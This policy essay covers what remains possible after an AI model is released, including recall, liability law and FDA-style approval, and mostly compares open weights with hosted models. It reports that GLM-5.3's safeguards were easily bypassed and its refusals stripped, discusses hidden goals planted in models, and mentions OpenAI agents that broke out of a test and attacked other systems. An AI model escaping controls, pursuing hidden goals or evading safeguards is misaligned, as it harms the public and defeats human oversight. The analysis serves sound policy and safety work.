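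The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the repair in place for everyone. Anthropic can also make repairs without interrupting service. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained another classifier while customers kept using the model.

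The suspension may well have been a mistake. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow finding. The Cato Institute complained that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. If officials can remove a model this easily, they can remove a good one on weak evidence. Published weights protect users from that, and the UK government's AI Security Institute lists as one of their benefits that no provider can change or discontinue them.

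### What changes when the weights are public

| Remedy | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harm | The provider can examine requests and answers | Nobody can see private use, but anyone can examine the weights |
| Warning users | The provider can contact its customers | The developer can post a notice but may not know who has a copy |
| Repair | The provider changes one system for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, and each user decides whether to switch |
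| Withdrawal | The provider ends access | The developer can delete its own copy, and other sites decide about theirs |
| Retrieval | The weights never left the provider's servers | Nobody can find and delete every copy |

Casper and colleagues reported 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. A mirror of OpenAI's page there shows 4.6 million in one month. Neither figure measures the number of users, because one company's servers may download the same files many times and one download can supply a whole organisation.

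The licence for gpt-oss-120b permits commercial use and modification, and the model runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b*). Several companies sell access to it through OpenRouter, which sends each customer's request to one of them (OpenRouter, *gpt-oss-120b*). If OpenAI deleted its own copy, many of these customers probably wouldn't notice.

The loss of a central provider affects monitoring most. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse and study new ways around the safeguards. No company can do this for everyone who uses gpt-oss-120b, and some people choose open weights because they don't want a provider to read their requests.

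Repairing a published model works only if users choose to install the corrected version. A hospital that learns its model gives bad advice will install a better one, but a criminal who finds a fault useful will keep the old one. Even robust safeguards are therefore a poor remedy for misuse, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

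### Microsoft's attempt to withdraw WizardLM-2

A team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it within hours. Android Authority reported that the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to an employee cited in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

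Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 8x22B because it had not been given a safety test, but several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a hosting company, put the model online at almost the same moment Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI then ran the missing toxicity test and published the findings as *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

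In July 2026, 27 months after the deletion, the copy on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page still had 9,808 downloads a month. Featherless offers the same copy as a commercial service on its *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) page.

Microsoft didn't make a determined attempt at recall. The copy is on one of the sites from which Microsoft deleted the original, and its licence allows redistribution, so the site had no obvious reason to remove it. Microsoft might have got more copies taken down if it had pursued them. But it acted within hours, and a developer who learns of a flaw after a year would have many more copies to pursue.

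### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted two more weeks to test it and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, states that this ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training.

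Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that a company must pass a security review only if its annual revenue is above $10 billion and it wants to offer the model to others as a service. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, credits Z.ai with delaying a release over such a risk at all, but notes that outsiders cannot judge what the two-week delay achieved.

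Anthropic then tested the published model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes the results. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can attack a component of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to trusted defenders, built 56. In another test, GLM-5.3 combined previously unknown browser flaws into a working attack in about a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from two known flaws for $20.40.

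GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. The model refused direct malicious requests, but it engaged with such requests in 64% of tests using one simple workaround and 92% using another. Anthropic also modified the model, which cut refusals from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests and left general scientific ability broadly the same. Other developers published their own modified versions within days of the launch.

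Anthropic sells hosted models, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with open ones. But it said its findings on GLM-5.3's abilities broadly matched those of CAISI, which has no such interest. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the best US models.

How much harm will follow is less clear. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". It also describes a more reassuring earlier test, in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of attack on none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best proprietary models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. That result offers little reassurance about GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview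 on the same benchmark.

Cornelißen argues that an attacker who can afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 could already have paid for a hosted model. He adds that defenders can now search their own code for flaws without a provider's filters refusing to help. These are real benefits, but nobody can cut off an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 privately, whereas a provider can close an attacker's account on a hosted model.

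When CAISI published its assessment, the weights had been public for 20 days. Z.ai could still restrict the version on its own servers, but anyone it refused could use another copy. If CAISI and Anthropic had finished their tests during the two-week delay, Z.ai could have used the results to decide whether to publish the weights.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Most people get weights from a few well-known sites, and many run them on rented computers. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a US ban could reach both Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. He expects that a banned model would survive only underground, where ordinary companies would avoid it. He also quotes a reporter, Tony Peng, who disagrees, saying that weights spread around the world in minutes and a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy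 accepts that US law cannot easily reach offshore hosts, so he proposes cooperating with other countries, particularly China.

Peng's objection is strong if criminals cause the harm, since they are the users most likely to keep a private copy. It is much weaker if the harm comes from a flaw that ordinary users don't want.

A model's size also affects where people can run it. GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 GB, and Cornelißen found that even the most heavily compressed version needs 217 GB, so most people would have to rent computers to run it. But a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a moderately compressed version, and gpt-oss-120b needs far less. A cloud company that only rents out machines may also not know which models its customers run.

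Hosting sites already remove some models on their own initiative, though not very consistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden.

### Tracing modified copies

A warning about one model should also reach people who use its derivatives. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, and the WizardLM-2 copy lists Mixtral 8x22B. These records are useful when uploaders are honest and careful, but some will omit the original model.

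Fingerprinting could fill some of the gaps. A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's weights or answers that tends to persist when somebody modifies the model, so an investigator can compare a suspect model with a possible parent. If researchers found a hidden goal in the original model, they could search public sites for derivatives and test each one for the same goal. They could also trace a faulty derivative back to its parent. Casper and colleagues point out that many people often modify an open-weight model in turn, and any of them could introduce a harmful behaviour, so the original developer may not be to blame.

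Fingerprints have much the same weakness as the codes on medical implants, which help only if a hospital scans them. An investigator needs access to a model, or at least to its answers, and won't have either for a copy on a private computer. Heavy retraining may also blur the pattern. Even a clear match shows where a model came from, but not whether the goal survived the changes. Casper and colleagues list provenance and forensics among the areas of open-weight safety with unsolved technical problems.

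### Outside researchers

Publishing weights lets many more people examine a model. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, allowed independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. UK AISI acknowledges that some of its research requires access to weights. Anthropic was also able to test a modified version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is closer to what a criminal would use. Z.ai could not test a modified version of Claude without Anthropic's help.

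Published weights also don't change, so researchers could use a better inspection tool invented in 2028 on exactly the model that people downloaded in 2026. A provider may have altered or retired a hosted model by then.

Researchers' scrutiny of a model with published weights resembles extra laboratory testing more than postmarket surveillance of drugs, because they can test what the model can do but can't see how it has affected its users. They also tend to study famous models, so an obscure derivative may get no attention. In *AuditBench*, access to the weights gave the investigator no decisive advantage.

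### Do old models fall out of use?

If people abandoned models quickly, it would matter less that nobody can recall them. The lead among open-weight models does change fast. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable as of June 2026, according to CAISI, but Kimi K3 then outperformed it, and by mid-September GLM-5.3 was ahead.

Some people keep using a model after a better one appears. WizardLM-2 still gets 9,808 downloads a month, more than two years after its developer withdrew it on the day of its release. That is about 0.2% of the 4.6 million for gpt-oss-120b. One month's figure can't show how fast its use is declining, and it leaves out everyone who runs a copy they already have.

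An old model adds little misuse risk once criminals can download a better one, but the overall danger hasn't fallen, because the better one is public too. If a base model had a hidden goal, newer models built on it might inherit that goal, so upgrading might not remove it. Some released models do share a base, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and WizardLM-2 and other derivatives of Mixtral 8x22B.

### If somebody finds a hidden goal after a year

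Suppose researchers discover that a popular open-weight model has been slanting its answers for a year whenever one government's interests are at stake. Most of its users would be victims of the flaw, so unlike GLM-5.3's criminal users, they would have a reason to cooperate. A public warning would lead many companies to change models, and they might lose little by switching because better models would probably be available by then. Hosting sites would probably remove the weights, and fingerprints could help find derivatives.

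Repairing the model would be harder. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it already knew how that version behaved. An earlier version of the slanted model might have the same goal, and anyone who retrained the model would need evidence that the goal was gone, which again means proving that something is absent. Users would be safer with a model built on an unrelated base model.

Nobody knows how much of the later harm these measures would prevent. If a flaw in the break-even example took 12 months to discover, the acceptable chance of a flaw would be 4.8% with a perfect recall, 3.4% if warnings and removals prevented 90% of the later harm, and 1% if they prevented none. Cooperation from users could therefore provide much of the benefit of a recall, but 90% is probably optimistic because some companies won't know which model is inside a product they bought, and others will have stopped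 maintaining theirs.

The measures would also do little against anyone who wanted the model to keep the goal. The government that benefited could keep offering the model, and a published account of what triggers the behaviour could help attackers exploit copies still in use. If the goal led to one catastrophic act instead of a steady slant in the model's output, a few remaining copies might be enough to cause it.

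The provider of a hosted model could end access on the day it learned of the goal. It might still struggle to find out what damage the model had done. If it kept conversations for only 30 days, it could not check those from the other eleven months.

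## Who pays if a published model causes harm, and can a regulator order it withdrawn?

Most remedies that apply after release get weaker once copies of a model are out of reach. Liability may not, because a court only has to find whoever is responsible for the harm, not every copy. Liability compensates people who have been hurt and deters companies from hurting them. Deterrence is especially valuable for a product that nobody can recall, because it works before release.

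### Lawsuits over approved drugs and devices

In the United States, a regulator's approval does not always protect a company from lawsuits. Diana Levine lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let her keep an award of about $6.7 million. It reasoned that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA, and that lawsuits help uncover risks the agency has missed. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court protected makers of generic drugs from similar claims because they have to copy the original label and can't change it on their own.

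Medical devices are different because Congress wrote some protection for manufacturers into the 1976 device law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the Supreme Court held that premarket approval barred most claims that a device should have had a different design or label from the one the FDA approved. Devices cleared through the weaker 510(k) route don't get this protection, so patients with ASR hips could sue DePuy. Courts dismissed many claims over the Sprint Fidelis heart lead, which had premarket approval, though Medtronic agreed in 2010 to pay up to $268 million.

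Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most US claims that Vioxx had caused heart attacks and strokes. If the drug caused about 64,000 extra clot events, as the APPROVe trial implies, the settlement comes to roughly $76,000 per event. The total is less than two years of Vioxx sales at their 2003 level of $2.5 billion. Johnson & Johnson, DePuy's parent company, agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to some 8,000 US patients who had needed their DePuy ASR hip implants replaced, or about $310,000 each.

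The US has a separate system for vaccine injuries. In the 1980s, lawsuits led several manufacturers to stop making vaccines for the US market, and in 1986 Congress created a programme that compensates people without proof of fault. Someone who suffers a listed injury within a set time after vaccination does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The programme had paid more than $5 billion by 2025, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The 1986 law also largely protects manufacturers from lawsuits, so deterring them from selling unsafe vaccines falls mostly to the FDA.

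### When the harm is larger than the company

Merck could afford to pay the claims over Vioxx. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, examines companies that could not pay for all the harm they might cause. A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability for harm beyond that amount gives it no further reason to be careful.

Suppose publishing a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $100 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is well worth taking, because it would prevent $500 million of harm on average. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. But a developer worth $10 billion can pay no more than that, so the precaution would lower its expected payments by only $5 million ($10 billion × 1/2,000). A developer that cared only about money would not take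 it.

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell showed that negligence can deter better than strict liability when companies can't pay in full for the harm they cause. In the example, a careful developer would owe nothing under negligence, so the precaution would save it $10 million instead of the $5 million it would save under strict liability. That is still less than the precaution costs. A developer worth $150 billion would save $150 million under negligence and $75 million under strict liability, so it would take the precaution only under negligence. But a court would have to decide what reasonable care required, and nobody has yet established how much testing for hidden goals is enough.

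Governments can require companies to carry insurance, as they do with drivers. An insurer that can observe how careful a company is will charge careless companies more. But insurers have long records of car accidents and none of AI catastrophes, and no insurer would cover a $1 trillion loss. In the US nuclear industry, each reactor operator must buy insurance, and all operators must share the cost of a major accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI could pay many more victims than one bankrupt company, but it would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion loss.

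Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that liability works better when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, and regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. All three conditions may hold for a capable open-weight model, which is a reason to use both liability and regulation.

### The EU's new liability rules

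The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, including software. It covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The directive's recitals, which explain its articles, specify that software includes AI systems, whether customers run them on their own devices or through the cloud (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024).

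Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of personal data files. If a criminal used GLM-5.3 to break into a bank's computers, the bank would have no claim. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves for a claim. A model whose answers favoured one government might therefore mislead millions of people, none of whom could claim.

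The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The stated reason is to avoid hampering innovation and research. Under the recitals, putting such software on an open repository does not by itself place it on the market. A university that published weights on Hugging Face would probably be exempt.

A company might not be exempt even if it charged nothing, because the directive treats free supply as commercial when it is part of a business. A developer that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service would probably have trouble claiming the exemption. The licence may matter too, because the recitals describe open-source licences as ones that let anyone run, change and distribute the software, whereas GLM-5.3's licence requires some very large companies to pass a security review first. The articles do not mention model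 weights, so a developer could also argue that a file of numbers is only information, which the recitals exclude. That argument seems weak, since the recitals explicitly include AI systems, but courts have yet to consider it.

Developers published gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3 before the new rules began, so the 1985 directive still governs those versions, though it is unclear whether that directive covers software. If somebody substantially modifies either model and supplies the result commercially after 8 December, the new rules treat the modified version as a new product.

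The rules also depend on each country passing its own law. Germany published its version in October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Britain may follow the EU, but Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) expects the Law Commission's final report only in late 2027.

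### Suing over a modified model

Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model, retrains it to advise heart patients and sells it as an app. The app tells a man to stop taking a medicine he needs, and he has a stroke.

The company that sold the app is the easiest to sue. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. The company can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its changes did not affect. That is possible for a car with new brakes, but retraining can change weights throughout a model, so it may be impossible to identify an unaffected part.

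The patient could also sue the original developer as the maker of a defective component if it supplied the weights commercially. If it didn't, the recitals make only the app company liable. An anonymous person who uploads a dangerous derivative for free is much harder to hold liable, because the patient may not be able to find them and the open-source exclusion may protect them anyway.

Next, the patient must show a defect, meaning the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. An app that tells a heart patient to stop a necessary medicine is probably defective. The original developer can reply that the defect probably did not exist when it released the weights and that retraining introduced it. Published weights help both sides here, because experts can test the original model and the app's version side by side.

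A hosted provider, however, cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after release if the cause was a software update, or the lack of a safety update, within its control. The directive defines control partly as the ability to supply updates. OpenAI can publish a new version of gpt-oss-120b but can't install it on anyone's computer, and it is unclear whether publishing alone counts as supplying an update.

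The directive also excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might therefore escape liability for a model with a well-hidden goal, which would leave the victims without compensation. But the tools in *AuditBench* found many planted behaviours, so a claimant could argue that the goal was discoverable. For a hosted model, the relevant knowledge includes whatever scientists learn while the provider still controls the product, but for published weights it may include only what was known at the release date. Countries can restrict this defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

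The patient must normally also prove that the defect caused his stroke, and he may need records of what the app told him. If a defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. These presumptions would help the patient a great deal, though defendants can rebut them.

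Someone hurt by a criminal who used an open-weight model would find it harder to get compensation. A third party's crime does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defect that contributed to the harm. But the victim would have to find out which model the criminal had used, and then persuade a court that helping criminals makes a model defective.

Even a successful claim is worth little if the app company has no money. The directive doesn't require companies to have insurance. It allows governments to set up schemes to compensate victims when a liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money, but doesn't oblige them to. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since September 2026, that lets people harmed by AI claim directly from a company's liability insurer, if it has one.

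Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. The longer limit would probably have covered many of the cancers that DES caused.

### Liability in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on AI liability, so US claims rely mostly on state law. California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. One bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't responsible because the AI acted autonomously. The other requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state can fine developers who break this second law, but the money does not go to victims. The law also gives officials no power to recall a model.

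Courts have begun to apply ordinary product liability to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot app for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her pursue claims over the app's design, and also let her sue Google, which she said had helped to build its models into the app. The parties settled before trial. Under the usual US rule, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration caused harm. A developer that publishes weights and has no further contact with the companies that use them could therefore avoid liability for integration, but not for defects in the model.

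Some members of Congress want clearer rules. Senator Josh Hawley argued that every other company has to pay when its faulty product hurts people (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). In October 2026, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what they would do about AI.

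### Should developers of open models be liable?

The European Parliament is split over liability for AI companies in general. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want AI firms to be liable like makers of other products. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules.

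There is a good case for protecting developers who publish their weights from unlimited liability. They may earn nothing from a model that helps hospitals, schools and researchers, yet they would have to pay for anything that went wrong. Henry and colleagues' model shows that, for products with large wider benefits, such liability could lead companies to give up on promising projects. A university could not buy insurance against every use that strangers might make of its model. A company that builds a heart app on published weights knows what the app is for, can test it on heart questions and earns money from selling it, so holding that company responsible seems fairer and more useful.

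On the other hand, the original developer chose how to train the model and knows the most about it. If the developer planted a hidden goal or failed to notice one, the app company has little chance of finding it and the patient has none, so the developer needs a strong reason to be careful before release. Exempting the developer from liability would also make publishing a model less legally risky than hosting it, even though a hosted model is easier to correct.

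Both arguments allow liability to be divided by cause, so that the original developer is liable for flaws in the weights it published and a modifier is liable for flaws it introduces. The EU directive is fairly close to this, but it excludes noncommercial developers and offers a defence for undiscoverable flaws. These exceptions don't seem very worrying for a small research model, but they are harder to justify for a model that could cause great harm, because the victims would bear a risk they had no part in choosing.

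Making developers strictly liable would still not solve Shavell's problem. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages in smaller cases when a company's conduct also risked a catastrophe too large for it to pay for. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still could. This would work only if courts could estimate that risk and smaller accidents usually came first, but a model might cause no accidents before a catastrophe.

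A fund like the vaccine programme could pay victims while protecting developers from lawsuits. But the vaccine programme covers injuries that doctors already recognise, whereas administrators of an AI fund would have to decide which of many bad outcomes a model had caused. A tax on each sale would raise nothing from models that developers give away, so the money would have to come from another source, such as a charge on large training runs. Without lawsuits or careful testing before release, the fund would also do little to deter developers from releasing harmful models.

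### Can the European Commission order a recall?

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model obey its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can make binding any commitments the provider offers there to reduce a serious risk. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

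Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the EU AI Act. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Act relaxes some paperwork for open-source models, but not for those that pose a "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies' systems, a Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But by early December it had announced nothing stronger than requests for information. The first, sent in late August, asked some developers, among other things, how they monitor models already on the market (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory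 Powers*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026) reports that campaigners then urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

An order to recall a hosted model could work within hours, as the US order against Fable 5 did, but an order to recall published weights would achieve much less. The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. A developer cannot do any of these to a copy on somebody else's computer.

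Orders under Article 93 also go to providers, and most people with a copy of the model are not providers. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most retraining uses far less. National authorities can act against some companies that sell products built on the model, which would probably be more useful than a second order to the developer. But issuing a separate order for each product takes time, and none of these orders would bind users outside the EU.

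For open weights, the power to order a recall may therefore be useful mainly for discouraging careless releases. A developer that expects a recall order and a fine has some reason to test more thoroughly before release. But the largest fine for a company with €1 billion of annual turnover would be €30 million, which is small compared with the harm that would justify a recall.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train. A system offered to others would also have to have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A developer that gave its model away might therefore earn too little for the bill to apply.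 If the bill did apply, the developer would have to keep the ability to shut the system down, which it could hardly do after publishing the weights.

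## Can AI models be approved the way drugs are?

A recall order does little about copies of a model that are already out of reach, so a regulator that wants to prevent harm from published weights has to act before release. Drug regulators have the power to do this. Several people have proposed giving an AI regulator the same power, and in 2026 a senior US official compared his government's plans for AI with the FDA.

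### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Gary Marcus told the US Senate in 2023 that he wanted an FDA-like system to weigh risks and benefits when companies deploy AI on a large scale. Later that year Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop developed the idea in *Safe Before Sale*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They wanted the most capable general models to pass a series of approval gates, with the burden of proof on the developer. In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a US research group, pointed out that the FDA's veto also makes companies that need approval produce information about their products that nobody would otherwise have.

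Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) contains a much more detailed plan based on the FAA's process for certifying new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model that used more than some large amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the experiments succeeded, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy the model and which safety and security measures the developer had to maintain.

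That last step suits hosted models much better than published weights, because a developer can't maintain safety measures on other people's computers. Salvador also wants developers to guard their models against theft, which would achieve little if they then published the weights. For an open-weight release, most of the plan's value would therefore have to come from the steps before publication.

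Drug approval began after a disaster. As Salvador recounts, in 1937 a US company sold a liquid form of a common drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and retrieved the 234 gallons that remained, but more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

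Carpenter and Ezell expect AI regulation to develop through similar trial and error, and they note that the FDA's system took most of a century to evolve. In 1937 the FDA could collect the remaining bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI harms may create conditions that are hard to escape.

### What the US government decided

In early May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared a planned review of AI models with the FDA's review of drugs. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony that day, telling reporters that the order "could have been a blocker". The draft order was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. It let developers choose whether to give the government access to their most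 capable models 90 days before launch, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It shortened the access period to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and required the National Security Agency and other bodies to build a classified benchmark for deciding which models qualified. In July the White House said there would be no "FDA for AI".

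Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the exemption includes Chinese models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing US media, adds that the government might still review an exempt model if its capabilities jumped. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News, so outsiders could not check these reports.

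If these reports are right, the government reviews hosted models, which are the easiest to correct, and exempts open models, which nobody can recall. One argument for this is that open models trailed the best hosted ones, so reviewers with limited time would probably find new dangers first in hosted models. But the gap can be small. Later in August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which CAISI judged to be only about four months behind the best US models at hacking. A review after a jump in capabilities would also come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

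Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the light approach by saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. The Cato Institute also opposes an FDA for AI, but it argues that the voluntary system has become "a licensing system in disguise". It took the suspension of Fable 5 as a sign that companies which refuse a review risk retaliation. The FDA at least must follow an established process and decide on technical grounds.

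Görgen, who is more sympathetic to regulation, makes a similar complaint. The FDA invites public comment on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. The draft order assigned the testing of AI models to an intelligence agency whose evaluations are secret. Secrecy affects safety as well as fairness, because outside scientists can find mistakes in a published drug review.

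US policy has kept changing since August. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Neither report mentions any power for the auditors to stop a release.

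Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force is considering requiring developers to report incidents. That would resemble the FDA's collection of reports on adverse drug reactions more than its approval of drugs.

Some members of Congress want to go further. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would grant a similar power and impose a duty of care on AI companies. In October Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would require developers to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluators.

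Anthropic's draft bill comes fairly close to approval regulation, but it reverses the burden of proof that drug companies face. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge of an imminent threat. The threat would have to be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. A suspected hidden goal in a model would rarely meet that test, because an evaluator would have to know what the goal was and show that it was about to cause a disaster.

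Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. On 24 November a White House official restated the administration's "strong support" for open-weight models, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*.

### Do open weights meet the conditions for approval?

According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug approval is workable because the FDA can identify a product and the firm responsible for it. The agency can also measure the product's risks, see whether the firm is developing and testing it, and stop firms from selling drugs without approval.

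A drug is a particular molecule, so results from thousands of patients all concern the same thing. A file of weights is easy to identify too, because software can compute a short code from it that will almost certainly change if a single weight does. But people who download the file often retrain the model or connect it to tools that let it browse the web and run programs, and either step can change the model's risks. Carpenter and Ezell note that nobody has settled how large a change makes a new product. If every change counts, a regulator will face far more applications than it can read, but if few do, its approval will extend to many models that nobody has tested, much as 510(k) clearance extended old evidence to new devices.

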